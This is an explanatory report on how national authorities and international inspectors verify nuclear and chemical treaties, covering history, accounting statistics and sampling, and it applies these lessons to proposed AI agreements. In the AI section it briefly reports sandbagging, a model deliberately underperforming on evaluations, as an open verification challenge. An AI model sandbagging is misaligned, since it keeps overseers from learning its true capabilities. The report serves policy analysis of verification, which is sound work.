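# National accounting systems and national authorities in the verification of international agreements

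## What national authorities do in a verified agreement

A national authority is the state body that carries out an international agreement at home and reports to the international body that oversees it. States need such authorities because treaties bind governments, but treaties on dangerous technologies mostly restrict the conduct of companies, laboratories and individuals. A government that promises to keep the ingredients of nerve agents away from weapon makers usually owns none of the plants that produce those ingredients. It has to pass a law that binds the owners, decide who may hold which substances, collect records, carry out inspections and punish violations. International verification, any process by which states judge whether others comply, builds on that domestic work to varying degrees.

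Most of the experience with this arrangement comes from three bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, applies safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, collect data on the world's chemical industry and inspect plants, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019). The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee tracks how states carry out Resolution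 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The committee has no inspectors and works largely from the 1540 matrix, a table of each state's laws and enforcement measures.

### From treaty text to company record

*Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by the OPCW's Director-General, states that the Chemical Weapons Convention "is not self-executing". In most countries a prosecutor cannot charge a chemist with breaking a treaty, because courts may not punish an act that no national law forbade at the time. Article VII therefore requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, to back the prohibition with penalties, and to extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad. A gap in one country's law also makes it harder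 for other countries to enforce theirs, since states often help with a foreign prosecution only if the act is a crime in both places. Governments were slow to close such gaps. In November 1998, more than 18 months after the Convention took effect, only 40 of its 119 members had told the OPCW what laws they had, and only 26 of the texts its staff had reviewed appeared comprehensive enough to work.

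Banning weapons is easier to legislate than controlling toxic chemicals, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives states the right to make and trade these chemicals for permitted purposes, but obliges each state to ensure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else. To do that, officials must know who holds the chemicals and why. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states draft these laws, therefore covers licensing, data collection from industry and the hosting of international inspections as well as criminal offences.

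Nuclear accounting in Australia is a complete example of the chain, which begins with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that places all of the country's peaceful nuclear material under IAEA verification. Such agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. Its seventh paragraph requires a state to maintain a "system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material" (quoted in the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols*, 2016). This system is usually called a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), and the body that runs it is the safeguards authority (SRA).

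Australia's national authority for nuclear safeguards is the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), which issues permits to possess nuclear material under the Safeguards Act. Its annual report for 2023–24 lists 115 permits in force at the end of June 2024. The holders include a research reactor site, universities and ports that ship uranium ore concentrate. Every holder must take a physical inventory once a year by finding every item and comparing the total with its records. ASNO evaluates any differences and inspects some sites. Its inspection at the University of Melbourne included an inventory and measurements with radiation detectors. It inspected the Honeymoon uranium mine twice before allowing the owner to restart production.

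ASNO then reports inventories and changes to the IAEA, whose inspectors carried out 22 inspection activities in Australia that year. On 1 September 2023 they verified the inventory at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales, where ASNO staff also helped identify and count nuclear material during the year. After ASNO had answered the IAEA's questions, inspectors also visited a private company that held no ASNO permit, to verify that it had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The legal basis for that visit was the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access. Without a right of this kind, inspectors would be able to check only the sites that the state itself lists.

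When states drafted INFCIRC/153, they bargained hard over how far the IAEA could rely on the work of national authorities. Under the agreed text, the IAEA must verify the findings of the state's system, make independent measurements and observations, take account of how effective the state's system is, and avoid needlessly duplicating its work. A good national system can therefore reduce the IAEA's inspections but cannot replace them.

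Not every national system includes all these steps. Britain's National Authority for chemical weapons is a unit in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority issued licences to 11 organisations for the most tightly controlled chemicals, which include nerve and blister agents, and allowed two of them to produce such chemicals. It also gathered returns from about 350 organisations and sent the resulting declarations to the OPCW on time. The OPCW made five inspections, three of them at plants that produce ordinary organic chemicals, and used sampling and laboratory analysis at one of those three. The report mentions no inspections by the National Authority, so OPCW inspectors may have been the first officials to compare a company's return with its plant.

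Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) made 20 on-site inspections in 2025 and sent the IAEA more than a thousand nuclear material accounting reports with about half a million lines of data, according to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state and accepts safeguards voluntarily, so the IAEA inspects only facilities designated for the purpose. It made 31 inspections at four of them. The country has 67 areas for which operators must close a material balance, plus more than 130 small holders of nuclear material. For most of these, the IAEA has little beyond ONR's reports.

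### Dishonest states and incapable ones

An outside body that receives a national report can doubt it for two reasons. The government may have knowingly left out material or plants, or it may believe its report and be wrong because its authority has too few staff, no legal power to enter a site, or poor measurements from the operators. The outside body cannot tell from the report alone whether an error is deliberate.

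Checks that help against a dishonest state rely on evidence the state does not control. The IAEA measures material with its own equipment, puts seals on instruments, takes environmental samples, makes some inspections without notice and asks for access to undeclared sites. Studying the country's laws adds little, because a government with a secret programme can have exemplary laws and well-trained inspectors. The training may even help it keep false accounts that balance.

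When a state is incapable rather than deceitful, a review of its law, budget and laboratory is generally more useful than surprise visits, because it can find the cause of errors that the visits would only turn up repeatedly. Such weakness is common enough to plan for. The OPCW's guidance on national implementation notes that in a country with little chemical industry, the National Authority can consist of one or two people inside a ministry. Some governments also have little experience with the subjects that the Convention covers. To address this lack of capacity, the OPCW has trained thousands of people since 1997.

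A discrepancy in nuclear accounts rarely shows by itself whether it was a mistake or deliberate. One Australian permit holder could not account for some depleted uranium, a dense by-product of enrichment that hospitals and industry use as radiation shielding. ASNO investigated, concluded that staff had probably used the items on the premises and failed to return them to central storage, and informed the IAEA in a special report. Its table of inventory differences for the year includes 32.93 kg of depleted uranium in shielding pots that nobody could locate. An outsider can reasonably read this as an honest mistake, because depleted uranium is of little direct use for a bomb, the state volunteered the discrepancy, and IAEA inspectors visit the country often enough to notice a pattern. The same entry would warrant closer scrutiny if it came from a government that had resisted inspection for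 years.

Even a well-staffed regulator has to explain discrepancies in its reports. ONR is still helping the IAEA understand why records at British sites differ from the reports ONR submits. ONR says domestic regulations and the international agreement require different formats, and the figures change when converted from one to the other.

Incapacity also matters because, whatever the government's own intentions, it can allow others to hold nuclear material without the government's knowledge. In October 2023 Australian officials investigated an individual who had a small quantity of nuclear material and no permit. They moved the material to a permit holder, identified it and reported it to the IAEA. A state without a working system might never have learned that the material existed, and its declaration would have been incomplete even though it was made in good faith.

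### Law, authority and results

An outside body can examine whether the necessary law exists, whether the authority has the powers, staff and independence to apply it, and whether the law achieves its intended results. The IAEA's list of outcomes for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements covers all three. National law should designate an independent SRA and give it adequate human, technical and financial resources. The state should evaluate and enforce compliance by everyone who possesses nuclear material, and know the quantity, use and location of all of it.

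Laws are the easiest of the three to check, since a lawyer in The Hague or New York can read them without travelling to the country. The OPCW looks for seven items, which it calls initial measures. Its annual survey shows why the existence of an office is weak evidence that the rest are in place. According to OPCW (2024), 192 member states, or 99%, had designated a National Authority, but only 140 had a full legal basis for issuing regulations and only 131 had fully extended their penalties to nationals abroad. Around fifty governments therefore had a National Authority but lacked full power to write detailed rules for companies.

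It is hard to judge from a distance whether an authority can do its job. The IAEA asks each state which of its offices have regulatory power, which carry out audits and which make independent measurements, and it considers the answers when it designs its inspection approach for that country. But an office may have all the necessary legal powers and still answer to a minister who wants the reactor finished, and a questionnaire filled in by the same ministry is unlikely to reveal this lack of independence.

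Results come closest to what the treaty is for, but they take the most effort to check because somebody has to go to the site. They can also mislead when they come only from the national regulator. Of ONR's 20 inspections in 2025, 18 ended with a green rating, meaning no formal action, and two with an amber one. Careful operators or lenient inspectors could equally produce those figures, and telling which requires a second measurement by someone else. Nuclear safeguards have an advantage here because an IAEA inspector can usually weigh or assay the same item again.

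A country can do well on one of the three and badly on another. For example, a country with no chemical industry may have nothing to misuse but also no law, and one with a model statute may never have sent anyone to inspect a plant.

### Compute limits, capability rules and use obligations

Proposals for international agreements on AI would also have states apply shared rules to companies, and how many of these national arrangements could be reused depends on what the rule covers. A compute limit restricts the computing power used to train or run AI systems, for example by requiring a permit for any training run above a set size. A capability rule covers what a model can do, whatever its size. For example, a developer might have to withhold a model that scores above a set level on a test of laboratory skills. A use obligation governs what people may do with a system or the safeguards that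 its provider or user must maintain, such as a requirement that providers keep deployed models from helping with biological weapons. The same model could be subject to all three kinds of rule.

Compute limits most resemble nuclear accounting. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that specialised chips are physical assets, which makes them easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. This would require purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility that can run checks without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of computing can achieve.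 That would weaken a fixed compute limit, because it would allow more capable models each year.

Capability rules avoid that problem but depend on tests. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation, as an open challenge. States would also have to agree on the tests and keep revising them.

Obligations on how AI is used tend to go to national regulators, partly because of where the evidence is found. Customer conversations, filter settings and incident files are records that companies regard as trade secrets and that privacy law may protect, so few governments would want foreign inspectors to read them. The line between proper and improper use also often depends on domestic law and on who is asking. In addition, there are far more users than large training sites, and national regulators already have the power to demand documents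 from them and fine them. The verification scheme of Harack and colleagues covers AI that runs in data centres and might in principle show that a particular safeguard was switched on, but deciding whether the safeguard stops the right requests requires judgement and can't be done by a chip.

Arms control already includes rules about use. Under the OPCW's model law, which follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals count as weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the OPCW checks the tonnage, equipment and sample contents they can observe against what the state has declared.

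The biological weapons example shows how much of this an AI regulator would have to replace. The law would need to define help, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask some of the same questions. The regulator would need the power to demand test results and records of refused requests, staff who understand microbiology as well as machine learning, and enough independence from a company that its government may be keen to promote. Inspectors would need to check how the live service responds when a knowledgeable person asks it for help with a pathogen. Questions good enough to test this may be too dangerous to share widely. The provider can also change the model or its filters between the national and international inspections, so two honest inspectors may get different results.

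## 1957 to 1977: the bargain over who checks nuclear accounts

The first long dispute over how far an international body should rely on another authority's inspectors concerned Western Europe. In 1957 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to develop nuclear power together. They needed American fuel and technology, which the United States would supply only under safeguards. The IAEA was founded the same year, so American officials had to choose between two inspectorates. Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, recalled in *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007) that some wanted the IAEA, which was largely an American creation. Others backed Euratom to strengthen Western Europe's unity and its ties with the United States, and in 1958 they prevailed.

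Euratom's inspectors had more authority than those of an ordinary international body, because its members had given it powers that took effect directly in national law. Operators had to tell Euratom how their plants worked and keep records for it, and it could inspect the plants and impose sanctions, according to the preamble of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), which later settled the dispute. Euratom also owned the fissionable material that its members held for peaceful purposes. In 1967 an American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that even the host country's officials needed Euratom's consent to inspect four facilities, according to a declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State.

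Euratom checked that nuclear material went to its holder's intended use, but the Euratom charter did not prohibit weapons. France could therefore be a member and still build bombs.

### Auditors or a second inspectorate

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Article III requires those other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Negotiators spent years on this article because it would let IAEA inspectors into plants that Euratom already inspected.

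Euratom's members had good reasons for wanting the IAEA to do no more than audit. A second team that repeated the weighing and counting would cost money and interrupt production, and might learn little that was not already in Euratom's records. In *Safeguards*, a 1971 collection of essays by five negotiators, West Germany's representative in Vienna, Ungerer, wrote that the IAEA saves money if it only has to verify what national systems find. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, also in the collection, went further and argued that safeguards should deter governments and need not catch them in the act. He thought statistical analysis of the flow of material could deter them, and that occasional visits by inspectors might not be the most reliable source of data.

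Industrial states without nuclear weapons also thought the arrangement unfair. West German, Italian and Japanese companies would have to open advanced plants to foreigners, while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would not. An Italian official told the Americans that France might attract nuclear investment as a result. West Germany and Italy also disliked the prospect of IAEA inspectors who were Soviet nationals. The West German government warned that if the IAEA applied its own safeguards, instead of verifying Euratom's, Euratom might break up and leave France free of controls.

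The Soviet Union dismissed Euratom's safeguards as "self-inspection", and this objection applied however competent the inspectors were. Fischer writes that Moscow saw the treaty mainly as a way for other countries to monitor West Germany, which was building plants that could produce plutonium and enriched uranium. If West Germany and its allies inspected one another, Moscow would have only their word for the results, even if every measurement was correct. Governments that wanted to help a partner acquire a bomb, or merely to avoid embarrassing it, would control the inspectors, the records and the decision to raise an alarm.

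This suspicion had some basis. The American negotiator George Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalls that West Germany and Italy doubted, among other things, whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. Some of West Germany's neighbours shared the Soviet worry, and some countries in East Asia felt the same way about Japan. Self-inspection would also have been hard to confine to Europe. Japan had no regional partners but demanded the same treatment as Euratom, and if competence alone earned an exemption, any industrial state could claim one. The United States, although allied with all of these countries, came to insist on independent checks. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote in *Safeguards* that inspectors need "objective evidence" before they conclude that a state has diverted nothing, and cannot rely only on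 what that state tells them.

The deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed a compromise in which Euratom would act like a company's own bookkeepers and the IAEA like the outside accountants who periodically check the books. Experts from the Euratom countries could not agree on the idea, and one American draft of the treaty left out the inspection article. Bunn and a Soviet delegate, Roland Timerbaev, had discussed a similar solution on walks in the mountains near Geneva. Together with one colleague from each side, they wrote a text that neither delegation had authority to negotiate, so each reported it home as the other's draft. The State Department history lists a Soviet compromise of 1 September 1967 that appears to be the same text. The text allowed states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States",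 which let Euratom negotiate for its members although the treaty never mentions it.

This wording left open what the IAEA would do inside Euratom's plants. Later that month the European Commission told member governments that Euratom could not accept more IAEA verification than the United States exercised over the material it supplied. American arms control officials saw virtually no chance of agreement on those terms. All of Euratom's members except France signed the NPT in 1968 and 1969 but put off ratifying it until they knew which inspections they would have to accept. This delay gave them considerable leverage.

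### The 1970 committee and its text

The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, set up a committee in April 1970 to draft the terms. The deadline was tight because states that had already ratified the NPT had to begin negotiating their agreements within 180 days and conclude them within another 18 months. Delegations from 48 states finished the main text in March 1971.

According to Fischer's longer history of the IAEA, the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe pressed for wide access and a right to verify independently. The industrial states without nuclear weapons wanted a detailed technical method and firm limits on inspectors. Japan proposed, unsuccessfully, that the IAEA verify only "the implementation of the control of nuclear materials by the State". Under that wording, inspectors could have checked whether officials followed their procedures,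 but perhaps not whether a plant held as much plutonium as the officials reported.

The agreed text was published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 enables the IAEA to verify the "findings of the State's system", including the quantities themselves. Verification must include, "inter alia, independent measurements and observations", so the IAEA has to make some measurements of its own but may also use other methods. It must also take "due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system". This gives a state credit for the quality of its accounting and control, but the paragraph gives none for a good reputation or reliable allies.

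Paragraph 31 contains the main concession to Euratom and Japan. The IAEA "shall make full use" of the state's system and avoid "unnecessary duplication" of its work, though the text does not define "unnecessary". An inspector who reweighs some fuel rods duplicates the state's work, but paragraph 7 requires independent measurements. Paragraph 31 can therefore only limit how many the IAEA makes.

Paragraph 32 lists eight measures that the state's system should include, as appropriate to the country. The state needs to measure the material that plants receive, produce, ship, lose and hold, and estimate the uncertainty of those measurements. It needs procedures for reviewing differences between a shipper's and a receiver's figures, taking physical inventories, and evaluating unmeasured stocks and losses. It must also keep records for each material balance area (a zone where operators can measure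 everything that enters, leaves or remains), ensure that the accounting procedures work correctly, and report to the IAEA. The list does not expressly require the state to send inspectors or take its own measurements. A ministry that collected operators' figures and checked their procedures could arguably comply, although Euratom did much more.

The industrial states also won limits on routine inspections. Inspectors would normally verify only declared material, at strategic points agreed in advance. The text caps the inspection effort for each type of facility, from one inspection a year at a small research reactor to several person-years at a commercial reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. A person-year is 300 days of access by one inspector, for up to eight hours a day. In return, the Euratom delegations accepted that special inspections could exceed these limits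 if the state agreed or the Board found them urgent and essential.

Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the IAEA need not prove that the state diverted anything. But the limits on access left inspectors with few means of finding what a state had omitted from its accounting reports. Until 1991, verification consisted essentially of checking whether those reports were accurate, according to Bytchkov and Carlson in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*.

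### Dividing the work with Euratom

Euratom's negotiators then tried to win back much of what the committee had refused. Their ministers had apparently instructed them to propose that Euratom apply the NPT safeguards, while the IAEA used "spot checks" to confirm that it was doing so effectively. The IAEA refused because the NPT gave Euratom no such role. Under the agreement signed in April 1973 (INFCIRC/193), each body applies its own safeguards and the IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's system. An attached protocol divides the daily work between them.

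| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Collects operators' reports, keeps central accounts and analyses them | Receives monthly reports of inventory changes, as well as material balance reports and inventory listings |
| Plant designs | Examines design information jointly with the IAEA | Verifies the information in co-operation with Euratom |
| Routine inspections | Spends more inspector-days at each plant than the IAEA | Attends some Euratom inspections and observes them where that is enough |
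| Samples | Takes samples from randomly selected batches | Normally takes its samples from the same batches at the same time |
| Inspection records | Sends working papers if the IAEA attended and inspection reports if it did not | Receives both |

The rule on observation comes closest to what Euratom wanted. Whenever the IAEA can achieve its purpose by watching Euratom's inspectors, it must do so. Its inspectors may carry out other checks if the agreed arrangements provide for them, or if an unforeseeable need makes them essential and urgent. Several provisions keep observation from becoming a formality. Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA how many items of each type it will examine, so that the IAEA can use statistical sampling to decide whether to attend. The two bodies also agree in advance on how to choose random samples and check measurement standards. Even so, an inspector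 who watches someone else weigh a container has less assurance that the scale was accurate than one who brought another instrument.

The agreed inspection effort is a ceiling on what the IAEA may do at a plant under normal conditions. It applies only while Euratom supplies its reports and carries out its share of the inspections. If the IAEA thinks Euratom has stopped doing so, a joint committee meets to discuss what to do and may propose changes to the ceiling.

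Euratom also had to rewrite its rules for operators. Under *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976), operators had to report changes in a plant's inventory within 15 days of the end of the month and send a material balance report within 30 days of taking a physical inventory. They sent these reports to the European Commission, which kept the accounts and reported to the IAEA, so national governments played little part in the accounting.

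The five Euratom members that had held back ratified the NPT together in May 1975, and their agreement with the IAEA took effect in February 1977. Japan's agreement, which took effect that December, closely resembled Euratom's, but Japan could have the same division of work only if it built a national system as technically effective and functionally independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators maintained that they had made these special arrangements for purely technical and organisational reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the treaty otherwise. The terms are therefore weak evidence of how far the IAEA could safely reduce its own inspections by relying on Euratom's competence.

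### Argentina and Brazil

Euratom's members were allies, whereas Argentina and Brazil had long been rivals. In the 1980s both were still outside the NPT, and Brazil ran an enrichment programme without safeguards. Its engineers reportedly drew on experience with uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in most enrichment processes, from a safeguarded German project. As relations improved and both countries gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to check Brazilian ones.

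Cross-inspection partly addresses the Soviet complaint about self-inspection, because an inspector from a rival country has a reason to be thorough. That reason weakens if the two governments grow close or want to protect similar secrets. The IAEA therefore also applies safeguards in both countries, under a joint agreement. According to Fischer, the two agencies co-operate closely, but each can verify compliance independently.

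### What a good national system is worth

None of these agreements settled how far the IAEA should reduce its inspections when a state's own accounting system is good. Paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153 lists the system's effectiveness as a criterion for setting inspection effort but does not specify how much weight it should have. Imai regretted that the committee had not had more time to discuss how often inspectors should visit, and noted that the committee had left much to later technical arrangements with each state.

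The question was still open a few years later, according to the IAEA's mid-1970s article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*. Most national systems checked only that operators could account for their material. If a state or group of states also continuously verified the accounts, the Board was willing to let the IAEA aim to detect only larger losses and verify inventories less often. The IAEA alone remained responsible for detecting diversion, and could increase its checks again if the state's system fell short. But nobody had quantified how much a stricter national system improved the IAEA's conclusions, and the parties settled the difference mainly by negotiation.

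Such a number is hard to find because technical effectiveness is weak evidence of a government's intentions. West Germany's nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe developed many of the concepts behind INFCIRC/153, yet the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany's nuclear programme. The IAEA's independent measurements are also among its best evidence of how good a national system is, so each inspection it gives up leaves it less able to judge whether it can give up another. In 1992, almost two decades after the IAEA and Euratom first agreed to avoid duplication, they adopted a "new partnership approach". According to Fischer, it reduced the number of IAEA inspections in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states by nearly 25%.

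## The 1970s and 1980s: how inspectors test a national nuclear account

Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 required the IAEA to check national accounts with its own measurements, but it did not specify how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect, or how soon. An advisory group of technical experts proposed figures in 1977, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). The group proposed 8 kg as the "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly what a state would need for a bomb after allowing for losses in manufacture. It also proposed targets for how quickly and reliably inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity, and for how many false alarms were acceptable. The IAEA accepted these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

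Cochran thinks 8 kg is far too much. He and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that a technically advanced state could make a 20-kiloton weapon with about 3 kg, and proposed cutting the threshold by a factor of about eight. Inspectors would then have a much harder task, because they would have to find a smaller loss among the same measurement errors.

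### From the plant to the state's reports

Nuclear accounting is like warehouse bookkeeping, except that much of the stock may be powder, gas or liquid inside machinery. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats accounting as the fundamental safeguards measure, with seals and cameras as important complements.

The IAEA first divides each facility into one or more material balance areas, using design drawings and descriptions that the state supplies. If a process step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a separate area around it, so that inspectors can check what goes in and out without studying the machinery. The IAEA also selects key measurement points, usually at entrances, exits and stores, where the material is in a form that operators can measure.

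To measure the plutonium in a can of powder, an operator weighs the can, takes a small sample and has a laboratory determine what fraction of the sample is plutonium. The scale, the sample and the analysis each add some error. Repeating a measurement tends to cancel random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly heavy.

The operator enters the results in a ledger and keeps the weighing slips, shipping documents and laboratory results that support each entry. It also keeps operating records, which describe how the plant ran. A reactor's power output, for example, helps to determine how much plutonium its fuel should contain. An operator that understated its plutonium would therefore also have to falsify the power records to match.

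The national authority prepares its reports to the IAEA from these records. Inventory change reports list receipts, shipments and other increases or decreases. After each physical inventory, the state sends a list of every batch the operator found, along with a material balance report that compares the total with the books. Few governments had experience of this work in the 1970s, and the United States began to train foreign officials in it. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *International training course on nuclear materials accountability for safeguards purposes* collects the lectures from an eleven-day course held near Santa Fe in 1980 in co-operation with the IAEA.

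IAEA inspectors compare the ledger with its supporting documents, the operating records and the state's reports. Staff in Vienna also match each reported shipment with the receipt that another plant or country reports. A government that exaggerated its exports to hide a loss would need the importing country to exaggerate its receipts by the same amount. At the plant, inspectors take the operator's list of items, update the book total to the day of the visit and check whether the material is there.

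### Material unaccounted for

The books predict how much material an area should contain, and the physical inventory shows how much the operator found. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF should be zero in an area that holds only countable items, such as fuel assemblies. Any other result means that there has been a mistake or an item is missing. In a plant that processes powders or liquids, MUF is rarely zero because every term in the equation contains measurement error. It can also be negative, which means an apparent gain of material.

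Suppose that a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and finds 505 kg at the end:

500 + 300 − 290 − 505 = 5 kg

Whether those 5 kg matter depends on how well the plant measures its material. Suppose the combined errors in all four terms give MUF a standard deviation of 2 kg, so the result is 2.5 standard deviations from zero. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, evaluators typically set the limit at two or three standard deviations. The result would therefore fail a test with a limit of two standard deviations (4 kg) but pass one with a limit of three (6 kg).

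If the errors follow a bell curve, the 4 kg limit would detect a real loss of 8 kg about 98% of the time, and the 6 kg limit about 84% of the time. But the 4 kg limit produces a false alarm in nearly 5% of balances where nothing is missing, compared with 0.3% for the 6 kg limit. A country with 60 such areas could expect two or three false alarms a year under the 4 kg limit, and each would need an investigation.

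The 2 kg needs to be checked as carefully as the 5 kg, because the operator calculates both. An operator that exaggerated its measurement errors could make a real loss look unremarkable. The IAEA therefore compares the claimed uncertainty with international standards for each type of plant. It also makes its own estimates using items that both an operator and an inspector have measured. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) discusses this kind of data. Bookkeeping conventions also affect the uncertainty. In an example from an IAEA statistical manual (1982), a uranium fuel plant more than doubled the uncertainty of its MUF by entering its own measurements of its output in the accounts, instead of using them only to check the figures for its input.

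A MUF beyond the limit may have causes other than diversion. The IAEA manual lists several, including material left unmeasured in the plant, a bias that nobody has modelled properly and a figure copied wrongly. It suggests comparing the result with past results from well-run plants, or estimating how much sloppiness is tolerable, but states that neither method is fully objective. Statistics can show that measurement error is unlikely to explain a loss, but inspectors still have to find the cause.

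### Comparing the operator's figures with the inspector's

A small MUF can be misleading too, because the operator supplies every number in the equation. If the operator in the example had taken the missing 5 kg, it could have reported a closing inventory of 510 kg and a MUF of zero. It could also have claimed that the 5 kg went into waste, which is hard to measure. The international standards allow an uncertainty of 25% for a waste store, compared with 0.5% for a plant that makes plutonium fuel.

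To catch such falsification, inspectors measure some of the items themselves and subtract their results from the operator's to get the operator-inspector difference. If the operator declares 2 kg in a container and the inspector finds 1.2 kg, the 0.8 kg difference is far too large to be measurement error by a competent laboratory. Inspectors also look for small differences in the same direction across many items. They multiply the average difference in a group of similar items by the number of items in the group, then combine the results for all groups into a total for the whole area, known as D.

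The IAEA manual shows how MUF and D work together. In its example a plant opens with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so 700 should remain. The operator secretly takes 100 and has only 600 left. It can then keep its books in several ways:

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false closing inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
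| Shipments overstated by 20 and closing inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening inventory understated by 100, closing inventory true | 0 | −100 | 100 |

D is negative in these cases because the false entries make MUF too low. Subtracting D from MUF removes the effect of the falsification and leaves the inspector's estimate of what is missing, which is 100 units in every case. Inspectors can detect the theft through MUF if the ledger is honest or through D if it is falsified, so the operator gains nothing by mixing the two methods.

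The example assumes that inspectors measure everything without error. In practice they measure a sample, so D is also uncertain. The manual illustrates this with 22 cylinders of enriched uranium that both the shipping plant and the receiving plant measured. The shipper's total for uranium-235 was 3.48 pounds (1.6 kg) lower than the receiver's, in a consignment of about 2,100 pounds. The standard deviation of the difference was 3.82 pounds, so ordinary errors could easily explain it. According to the Los Alamos paper *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, D is even less certain when an operator falsifies only some items, because the result then depends on which items the inspector happens to choose.

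The order of the tests determines how far the IAEA relies on national data. Inspectors first compare their measurements with the operator's. According to *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)* (Avenhaus, 1981), if they find no significant difference, they use the operator's data to draw up the material balance. The IAEA can therefore use thousands of measurements it did not make, provided it chose for itself which ones to repeat.

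### How many items to measure

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything. The number they need depends on how many items an operator would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. The IAEA's formula is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

Here N is the number of items in a group, n is the number to check, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and r is the number of items the operator must falsify. If an inspector picks n of the N items at random, the chance of missing any particular item is 1 − n/N. The chance of missing all r falsified items is approximately (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

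Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. To obtain 8 kg, the operator must empty four, so r is 4. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and the inspector must check 88 containers. A 50% chance requires checking 32, and a 20% chance, the lowest of the IAEA's common verification levels, requires 11. As Krieger and Burr point out in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, detection here means finding at least one falsified container. The formula is an approximation that slightly overestimates the sample needed, since an exact calculation for 90% gives 87 containers.

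Inspectors have to check a larger share of the items when each one holds a lot of material. If one container held a full significant quantity, the operator would have to falsify only that one, and an inspector would have to check 180 of the 200 to have a 90% chance of finding it. In the manual's example of 360 items with only 0.375 kg of plutonium each, 48 checks give a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg.

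The operator could also take a little from many containers. That makes a falsified container easier to pick but harder to recognise. Counting can reveal a missing container, but smaller losses call for better instruments. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure radiation from outside a container typically have an uncertainty of 1–10%, and laboratory analysis of samples 0.1–1%. For the same store and a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives these figures:

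| How the operator takes 8 kg | Containers falsified | Containers to check | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the plutonium from each container | 4 | 88 | Simple check that plutonium is present |
| A quarter from each | 16 | 27 | Radiation measurement from outside |
| 2% from each | 200 | 3 | Laboratory analysis of samples |

An inspector can therefore give most of the sample a quick check and reserve the slow, expensive analysis for a few containers. But the formula ignores measurement error, so the smaller numbers are minimums. When each container is missing only 2%, an inspector with imprecise instruments may have to analyse many more than three.

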